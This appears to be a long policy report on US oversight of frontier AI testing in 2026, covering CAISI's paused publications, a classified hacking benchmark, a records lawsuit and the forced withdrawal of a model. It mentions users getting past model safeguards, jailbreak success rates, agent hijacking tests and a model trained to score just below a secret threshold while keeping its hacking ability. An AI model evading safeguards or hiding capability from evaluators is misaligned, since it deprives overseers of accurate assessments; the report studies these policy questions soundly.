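On June 9, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources in reporting that administration officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's account. The pause was to last while agencies implemented Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed a week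 earlier and which set up the classified hacking benchmark. The Journal also linked the instruction to growing fear that people would use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

It isn't clear which of these concerns mattered more, and they call for different policies. If officials wanted to stop agencies from publishing conflicting results while they built a new process, the pause should end once that process is running. If they feared that the reports would help attackers, they had reason to withhold certain details for as long as attackers could use them. Neither concern requires halting all reports.

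Officials also disagreed about which agency should lead. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the order gave the classified testing process to CISA, the Treasury Department and the NSA. CAISI wasn't included, although it had agreements with the developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

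Each side had a reasonable case. The NSA has hackers who can judge whether a model's attack is new, and it can compare the attack with secret ones. CAISI has working relationships with the companies, and most of their engineers can read its unclassified results. Adding CISA to the group helped less than it might have, because the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week before the halt. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston described the president's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort", which left open who was in charge.

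The accounts describe an instruction not to publish, and they don't mention officials classifying CAISI's reports. Such an instruction is looser than classification, since CAISI's staff could still discuss an unclassified result with an engineer who had no clearance. But the limits on classification don't apply to it, so nobody has to identify the damage that publication would cause or set a date for the secrecy to end. Anyone can request an unclassified report under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold trade secrets and internal deliberations, and a test score may be out of date by the time an agency answers.

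Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that the center was continuing its tests and research as usual during the halt on public reports. The halt therefore saved hardly any of the cost of testing, and it let fewer people learn from the results.

### Two letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected first. In a June 26 letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers, as well as the companies and testing groups that build on their work. He also noted that under the June order, the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers and researchers. His office released the letter on June 30 in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

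Budd's request was mild. He asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and that the administration "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or sabotage AI systems with malicious prompts and poisoned training data. Both CAISI reports he cited were about DeepSeek models, so the administration could publish reports on Chinese models and nothing about American ones, and still claim to have given him much of what he wanted.

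Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), had a different complaint. He wrote to Lutnick on August 13 that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The AI Action Plan had told the center to study whether those models repeat the party's talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

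He asked Lutnick four questions and wanted answers by September 1:

- Why had the administration removed two of the center's leaders, taken down documents about the testing agreements, and blocked reports on models?
- How would the department respond to the security problems of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and prevent similar incidents with later Chinese models?
- How would it measure and reduce the risks from Chinese models with published weights while the center had no permanent director?
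- Would the center test future Chinese models for disinformation, propaganda and censorship?

Khanna's letter suggests that the halt still allowed CAISI to publish on some subjects. He asked why officials had blocked CAISI's reports, but he also quoted a report on Kimi K3 that CAISI had published three weeks earlier.

Neither letter asked for secret test questions or scores. Lutnick could have explained the reasons for the halt, its scope and its expected end in a page of unclassified text. When the Associated Press asked about the center in November, nearly ten weeks after Khanna's deadline, the White House sent a general statement about its AI policy and didn't answer the specific questions.

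### What the center published before and after June

NIST's website doesn't support the Associated Press's November 8 statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The table below lists the model reports found on NIST's pages or in the letters and articles that cite them, and the main guidance and test material that followed the halt.

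| Date | Publication | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Joint test with the UK institute | American model: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| December 2024 | Joint test with the UK institute | American model: OpenAI's o1 |
| September 30, 2025 | Evaluation of several DeepSeek models | Chinese models: abilities, security, censorship |
| December 12, 2025 | Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking | Chinese model: abilities, censorship, number of downloads |
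| May 1, 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chinese model: abilities |
| **June 9, 2026** | **The Journal reports the halt** | |
| July 17, 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model: abilities, security, safeguards |
| July 23, 2026 | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute | Chinese model: hacking |
| September 17, 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model: hacking |
| October 2026 | Key practices for handling incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Guidance for developers and testers |
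| October 28, 2026 | DualChem, which Scale AI published | Chemistry benchmark from a joint project |
| November 24, 2026 | Draft practices for measuring uplift | Guidance for testers |

CAISI released three reports on Chinese models in the 252 days between September 30, 2025 and the news of the halt, and another three in the 100 days after that news. The later reports didn't take longer to appear, either. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. After the halt, it took 31 days for GLM-5.2, 34 for GLM-5.3 and 7 for Kimi K3. If the halt ever covered Chinese models, it had ended for them by mid-July.

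NIST's pages show no report devoted to an American model since the two joint tests of late 2024. This gap began about a year and a half before the June instruction, which in practice turned a habit into a policy. The change was less abrupt than the Associated Press suggested when it wrote that the center had "suddenly" stopped releasing reports on how safely certain systems performed. The AP's broader statement is easier to understand, because NIST's list shows no model assessment of any kind in the seven weeks before the story appeared.

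NIST's list omits CAISI's published evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, so it could also be missing a report on an American model. The list does include a 2025 post about work with American developers, so the center hadn't been entirely silent about them. Neither point changes the overall pattern much.

### American scores in reports on Chinese models

The reports on Chinese models still include results for American models for comparison. An appendix to the GLM-5.2 report gives scores on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model receives software with a known flaw and tries to build an attack on it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had first given only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, scored 57.2%, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

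The Journal linked the halt to fears about Mythos. Within six weeks of that story, the government published hacking scores for Mythos Preview with its outer filters off. Publishing them was probably harmless, since the software flaws used in ExploitBench are public and a total score doesn't reveal how to carry out an attack. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that scores for American models are too dangerous to release.

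The joint Kimi K3 report came out six days later, and its text refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Officials may have tightened the rules between the two reports, or the British and American authors may have preferred not to name the models.

Publication also exposes discrepancies. The GLM-5.2 report gives that model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the same model 24% on the same benchmark. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The testers may have changed their software or settings between the two runs. Because both figures are public, anyone can notice the difference and ask about it. If only cleared officials had received the reports, fewer people could have compared them, and those officials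 might have relied on whichever number they saw first.

### Which subjects disappeared

Khanna was right that the censorship results were missing from CAISI's later reports. In December 2025 CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when users asked in Chinese, and with 7% when they asked in English. The 21-page GLM-5.2 report of July 2026 covers general ability, hacking, safeguards, and how easily outsiders can hijack the model when it works as an agent, but it has no censorship section. The later assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 covered only hacking, so their omission of censorship is weaker evidence that CAISI decided to drop the subject.

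Secrecy is a poor explanation for the omission, because a score for how often a Chinese model repeats official views on politics contains no American secret and helps nobody build a weapon. CAISI may have moved its few staff to hacking tests after Mythos, which would be defensible. Officials may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists assessing "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems as part of the center's mission, so staff may still be running the censorship test without publishing the results.

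The public reports still covered dangerous subjects. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. It kept the questions private. Its graders measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. This makes the result less informative, because a detailed answer may be wrong. But not checking correctness also avoids the problem that arose in the nuclear tests, where confirming a correct answer can reveal a secret.

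Chemistry results became public through Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests. It developed the DualChem benchmark with the center and published it in October. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark's 600 questions, whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. The models generally answered about half correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

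DualChem suggests a way around the halt, because a private partner can publish what the center helped to make. But the partner then has a good deal of control over what readers learn. Scale also sells testing services to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge the benchmark.

The center has published freely on methods. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which it wrote with the NSA and CISA, two of the three agencies in charge of the classified benchmark. The document gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or testing. The ninth is to notify the government, and the tenth is to "Share Information Publicly". In November the center asked for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026),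 by February 22, 2027. Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could already do.

Guidance on methods helps developers and outside testers, but it can't replace results. A company can follow every recommended step in an uplift test and still not know what the government found when it tested the company's own model.

### Why officials might publish one country's results and withhold another's

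There are legitimate reasons to treat American models differently. Developers lend them voluntarily, sometimes before release, and a company that expects an embarrassing report could refuse the next request. The government would then lose early access to the model, which may be more useful than a public score. CAISI doesn't depend on Chinese developers in this way. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran the model on its own cloud servers. A public report is also the most practical way to warn American businesses about a foreign model that they can download.

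The center publishes least about the models that outsiders would find hardest to test themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are public. Twelve days after CAISI's report on GLM-5.3, Anthropic researchers published another, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Readers can check this by downloading the model and trying the techniques. But most outside researchers can't get an unreleased American model with its filters off, so if CAISI withholds its results, they have to rely mainly on the developer's account or on what the British institute publishes.

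Skeptics can also point to the center's mission. CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government, and NIST expects it to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. That gives it an incentive to publicize the weaknesses of Chinese models and stay quiet about those of American ones. The available accounts of the halt describe concern about misuse, a new executive order and a struggle between offices, and don't show that this incentive was the motive. But a business comparing an American model with a Chinese one can read the government's criticism of only the Chinese model.

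CAISI had already found a format that could meet most of the legitimate concerns. Its GLM-5.2 report combines public and private benchmarks, describing each private test in a few sentences and giving the results without the questions. The center could report on American models the same way, after giving the developer time to fix any weakness the report would expose. Developers might still object to the publicity, and some would probably bargain over the wording, but the joint reports of 2024 show that at least two developers once accepted being written about publicly.

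### Who learns the results now

The people who decide what to publish have changed several times. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Khanna wrote in his letter that the White House had ousted Fall too, but the Commerce Department confirmed only that Fall was stepping down. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while still running the rest of NIST. A permanent director would have had more time, and perhaps more standing, to argue for releasing a report that other officials wanted to hold back.

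Money also affects who gets the results. The Associated Press put the center's annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer put it at about $15 million for 2026, because it included half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. With so few staff, writing public reports takes time away from testing, and the center may reasonably serve other agencies and developers before the public. This could explain why there are few reports, but not why they are about Chinese models, since the center had already tested American ones and needed only to write up the results.

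In the fall, officials asked the center's staff to report informally to an office of the White House, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Supporters thought this might bring the center more attention and funding. Critics feared that political appointees could change or soften findings to suit the industry. Getting results to the White House quickly may make them more useful, especially if a dangerous model is about to go on sale. But an informal arrangement leaves few records of who saw a draft and what they asked the staff to change. Outside experts can check a published report's conclusions against its data, but if the report isn't published, only the staff, the developer and the officials who might have asked for the change could notice a softened finding.

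A bill in the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer expected this to make the center more stable and harder for a hostile administration to abolish. As Transformer described it, the bill would mainly let the center continue its current work, which since June has included testing American models without publishing reports on them. To change this, Congress would have to require the center to publish its reports, or at least to explain within a fixed time why it is withholding one.

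## The classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409

While officials were halting CAISI's public reports in June 2026, other agencies were starting work on a hacking test that would be secret from the beginning. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, sets out the instructions for the test in less than a page. By the end of October, the administration was withholding the test, the threshold and the rules of the related voluntary program, although an official had said in August that the rules weren't classified.

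### What section 3 says

The order gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the program. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, which takes part through the director of NIST. NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, therefore has only an advisory role.

Section 3(a) requires the three agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models to compare their scores. The agencies must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify. The order also covers what a model can do, not what it tends to do, so a model that hacks only on request could get the same score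 as one that hacks unprompted.

One clause deals with who gets the results. It tells the agencies to do this work while "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". That leaves open most of what a developer would want to know:

- "Such assessments" could be one-word verdicts, total scores, breakdowns by task or full transcripts.
- "Developers" could mean only the company that made the model, or also rivals who want to check their own models for the same ability.
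- "Researchers" could mean cleared staff at a national laboratory or a university group without clearances.
- The clause sets no deadline, so a result could arrive after the model is on sale.
- It doesn't say who decides what is "appropriate".

The order also doesn't assign anyone to write unclassified versions of the results for developers' engineers.

The next sentence is just as unclear: "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The previous sentence mentions determining only the threshold, so on a literal reading the director sets it and the order doesn't say who applies it. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, an analysis from a think tank that broadly welcomed the order, take the sentence to mean that the director decides which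 models pass the threshold. Senator Budd thought it let the director decide when to share assessments. The literal reading fits the grammar best, but the program can't work unless someone also makes the other two decisions, and the NSA is most likely to make both.

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access to it for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen their defenses. The public may get the model later still.

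Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that lent its model for two days would comply with the order. A May draft had asked for access at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). Rosen and O'Brien noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them.

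The order also doesn't explain how testers would get access to a model to find out whether it is covered, since it offers the government access only to covered models. The framework may address this, or the agencies may rely at first on the developer's own test results.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense (2026)). He also argued that handing over a model is voluntary but being labeled isn't. That is true mainly of models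 already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. Before release, the NSA needs the developer to give it access to the model.

### One model's path through the process

Suppose a company plans to give a new model to ten banks and utilities on November 1 and sell it to everyone from December 1. The company's own tests show the model can break into a small office network. The table follows the order's text and assumes testers run the model on a government network.

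| Step | What the developer learns | What the government learns | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| September: the developer asks whether the model is covered | Nothing new; it has its own results but not the threshold | That the model exists, and what the developer reports about it | Nothing |
| Testers run the benchmark | Little, since it can't see the questions | The score and the tasks the model solved | Nothing |
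| The NSA director decides that the model is covered | The verdict, and the reasons if officials think it "appropriate" | Cleared staff with a need-to-know learn both | Nothing |
| October: the government uses its 30 days | Any findings that officials pass on | Which real software the model can break into | Software makers learn of a flaw only if someone tells them |
| November 1: trusted partners get the model | How the partners use it | Who the partners are | Partners can test the model themselves; excluded companies learn nothing |
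| December 1: public release | How customers use it | How the public version differs from the one it tested | The public can read whatever the developer publishes, without the classified findings |

The developer is most likely to miss useful information when it gets the verdict. Suppose the benchmark showed that the model was unusually good at attacking power plant control systems, an ability the company had never tested. If the company is told only that its model is covered, it will probably strengthen its safeguards against attacks on office networks, the one danger it knows about. A rival with a similar model won't be told anything about the result.

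A verdict of "not covered" could also mislead. If the threshold is 60 and the score has a standard error of three points, a model whose true ability is 57 will reach it in about one run in six. A developer that saw a score of 59 would know to be careful and might ask for another run. Without the score, it might treat a narrow miss as a sign that the model is safe.

### The framework and the companies

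On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the agencies had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. The official wouldn't describe it, and said the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's court filing, *Complaint* (2026), quotes the remark.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft of the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended a White House meeting about it on August 4, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Those companies did not necessarily join the program, and the administration hasn't named the ones that did or their trusted partners. In late August the NSA's deputy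 director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The order offers access only to covered models, but the NSA can't tell which models are covered until it tests them, so it has a reason to ask for all of them.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. According to people briefed on the meetings, it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026)). Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, departs from the order, which bases the covered-model label on hacking ability. An open model and a closed one could get the same score and be treated differently. The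 administration may have excluded open models because early access is most useful when the developer can still control who gets the model. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that by August 5, officials were considering adding them.

During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and officials from several parts of the administration would examine it. The company's employees would have limited access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that this could limit a company's internal use of a model before release, which earlier proposals for AI oversight had often left out. But if the limits also applied to safety engineers, they would slow repairs while the government was finding problems.

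In September, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that people close to the program still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to define a covered model. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Publishing the framework would help excluded companies, but it wouldn't settle questions that the text leaves open.

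### The lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the program. It sent them to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury Department, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It also asked for the same records on GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the June order created. The group said it wasn't asking for the benchmark or the threshold.

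Protect Democracy sued on September 1. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), it asked the court to make the agencies hurry, because each new model went through the review under rules that outsiders could not examine in time.

OSTP released 132 pages within about two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced many of them and reported that OSTP had blacked out nearly all the substance. Readers could learn little more than that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussions.

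In mid-September the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms, the documents naming trusted partners and the legal authority. The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. ONCD had sent the refusal on October 30 on behalf of all four agencies. The most detailed account of it comes from a little-known news site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. An index described each one:

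| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects national security information only if officials have properly classified it. The agencies' use of the exemption is hard to reconcile with an official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document afterward. The 2009 order on classification allows this even after a freedom of information request arrives, if a senior official directs the decision and considers each document separately. Perhaps only a few sentences are classified, but then the agencies should have released the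 rest, and they wrote that they couldn't separate out anything releasable. If the whole framework is classified, company employees needed clearances to read it.

The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This wording doesn't match the definition of any of the three classification levels, though it is closest to the "exceptionally grave damage" that defines Top Secret. The claim is surprising because the administration had already gone over the seven pages with a room full of technology companies.

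The other exemptions fit some records better than others. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and the agencies cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects threat information that companies share with the government, so it fits poorly with rules the government wrote. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. The agencies argued that they had drawn the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which is a good reason to withhold the partners' names but not the criteria for choosing them.

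Exemption 5 covers legal advice, presidential communications and deliberations before a decision. A draft order is a clear example. The exemption less clearly covers the framework, because officials had called it complete. But Forlini described the version that companies reviewed on August 4 as a "current draft", and if officials were still revising it, the agencies have a better argument for withholding it.

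The D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, restated that an agency can win such a case on its own sworn statements only if they give reasonably specific reasons and no contrary evidence undercuts them. The August remark looks like contrary evidence, but a judge may give little weight to an unnamed official quoted in the press. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

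The index shows that the government was clearing partners by June 25, five weeks before it finished the framework. Because the partners came from developers' customer lists, a hospital or utility that wasn't already a customer may have had no way to become a partner. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and its only record on legal authority is the draft order from May. A fuller legal analysis may exist elsewhere, perhaps at the Justice Department, which wasn't among the four agencies.

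### The government's best case

A hacking benchmark differs from most safety tests because the people it is meant to guard against can read it and adapt. Publishing it would show foreign intelligence services which attacks American officials are looking for, and they could then favor attacks that are missing from it. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, a critique for the news site Tech Policy Press, Hickok (2026) accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

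The NSA says it contributes technical expertise and "extensive threat insights". It knows something about the methods foreign hackers use and the targets they fail to reach. Tasks built on that knowledge would show whether a model could help real adversaries do things they currently can't, while public benchmarks only allow guesses about this. If the NSA had to publish its tasks, it would probably leave out the best ones.

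There is also a serious argument for keeping parts of the framework secret. A list of trusted partners would show attackers which organizations can use a powerful hacking model before everyone else has had time to fix the flaws it finds. Some of these organizations are probably easier to break into than the developer. Details of how testers store the model and log access would also help an intruder. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

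Finally, the program depends on companies that can withdraw from it, and they may speak more frankly about a weakness if they know it won't appear in a public report. Officials can also change private rules quickly when a new model makes them obsolete, and defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the document was still evolving.

These arguments for secrecy are strong for the tasks, the partners' names and the security arrangements, but weak for the basic procedure. A foreign spy gains nothing from knowing which office a developer should call, which agencies review the model or how to ask for a second test. A document that is still changing needn't be secret either, since agencies often publish drafts, as CAISSI did in November with its guidance on measuring uplift.

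### Would publishing the threshold help anyone cheat?

A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train its model to score just below a known threshold. If it did this by removing hacking ability, the government would have little reason to object. The danger is a model that scores below the threshold but keeps the ability. To build one, a developer would need to know what the tasks look like, so keeping them secret prevents most cheating even if the threshold is known.

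The developer also needs a reason to cheat, and it has less of one if it can freely decline a review. Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought that participation might become close to mandatory, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department had also used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Pressure to take part gives companies more reason to aim just below the threshold.

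Large developers can estimate the secret threshold from how their own models are labeled. Suppose a company's hacking test ranks models much as the NSA's does, and four successive models score 40, 50, 58 and 66. If the NSA labels only the last one, the company can infer that the threshold lies between 58 and 66 on its own scale. A start-up with only one model can't make this comparison. Secrecy therefore hides the threshold best from small companies, which are also the least able to prepare for a surprise review.

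Adversaries would learn little from the threshold number alone. If the NSA announced that the threshold was 62% on a secret test, a Chinese developer couldn't tell whether its model would reach it. A threshold on a public test would be more useful to them, but foreign developers can already compare their models with American ones on those tests, sometimes using scores that CAISI published. A list of covered models would also roughly reveal the threshold, because anyone could look up how those models scored on other tests.

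Changes to the threshold over time might reveal more. If the NSA raised it sharply, foreign analysts might infer that American defenses had improved, or that the agency had stopped worrying about some kind of attack. This is a reason to withhold the exact figure and each adjustment to it, but not to withhold a description of the threshold in words.

### Criteria, oversight and the NSA's double role

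*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argued that "specific, targeted restrictions" could protect attack details while the government published its definitions and criteria. The argument is convincing for definitions, because the leaked definition of a covered model would be of little use to a hacker and companies need a better one to know whether the program applies to them. Only some of the criteria are safe to publish. The government could safely announce that it tests whether models can find flaws, move through a network and avoid detection, but the scoring rules for a single task might describe the attack itself.

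Londoño also wanted a government test to provide a second opinion on a company's safety claims, so that businesses using a model could tell their own mistakes from hidden faults in it. Businesses would need published results for that, not just published criteria. Even then, a result from this benchmark would show only that a model is good at hacking, which a bank might see as either a risk or an advantage.

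Others made a similar distinction. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". A September letter to President Trump from 28 groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the progressive Center for American Progress, accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions but called for the standards, requirements, structure and "operational details" to be public (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Publishing the operational details would go too far if they include how testers guard the models. Its stronger argument is that if only the largest developers know the rules, customers may come to trust their models more than those of smaller labs.

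Hickok's main concern was oversight. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hickok contrasted this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and courts or independent experts can later examine the records. The Freedom of Information Act still applies, as Protect Democracy's lawsuit shows, so the critique overstates the problem when it says that people can't use information requests, though the act has produced very little. Congress can also request a classified briefing without authorization from the order, but members have to know what to ask for, and an agency can delay its answer until the model is old.

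A regular summary would fix much of this at little risk. It could give the number of models tested and labeled, the average length of a review, and how often officials passed their findings to the developer. None of these figures would describe an attack. If officials labeled many models but passed on few findings, Congress would know that the "as appropriate" clause wasn't working.

Because the NSA both sets and applies the standard, it could move the threshold to get the result it wants, and outsiders couldn't see whether it had. It has a stake in the outcome, since a lower threshold would bring more models into the program and give its own hackers early access to more tools. Testers may also find software flaws that the NSA would rather exploit than report. No public evidence shows that the agency has manipulated the threshold or kept flaws secret to exploit them, but a classified process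 would be unlikely to produce such evidence.

As a safeguard, the order has the NSA director consult CISA and the White House officials, who can object, but the director decides. Before the order, the administration had appeared to favor putting intelligence agencies in charge, while the Commerce Department competed with them for the work (Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026)). Giving Commerce all of the work would have lost much of the NSA's expertise. A better division would follow Rosen and O'Brien's reading of the order, in which several agencies agree on the threshold and the NSA applies it. Rosen and O'Brien also criticized the order for giving independent evaluators no apparent role. Cleared assessors from a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a nonprofit laboratory that works for an agency under a long-term agreement, could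 rerun a sample of the tests and report disagreements to Congress.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A secret threshold would be much harder to defend under such a law. If the duty to submit a model depended on the classified threshold, a company could be penalized for releasing a model it had no way of knowing was covered.

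## The June 2026 government directive on Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department forced Claude Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic had released the model on June 9. After a warning that users could get past its safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it under export controls, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone that night. The model became available again on July 1. The government has not published the evidence it acted on.

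### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access so they can secure their software. US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government the release date several times and that officials hadn't objected.

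Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which drew on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials. The White House asked the NSA for help, and the agency replied that users could strip away Fable's safeguards, according to unnamed sources in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026).

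An Anthropic source told Axios that at about 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" but didn't say what the threat was. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m. Protect Democracy therefore understated the time when it told a court that the directive had led to a worldwide suspension within 90 minutes.

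Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, in confidence, that it needs a license to export something. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before offering either model to anyone abroad or to foreign nationals in the United States, including its own employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer. Its other models stayed available. Lutnick apparently wanted the two models offline. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called to discuss taking them down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

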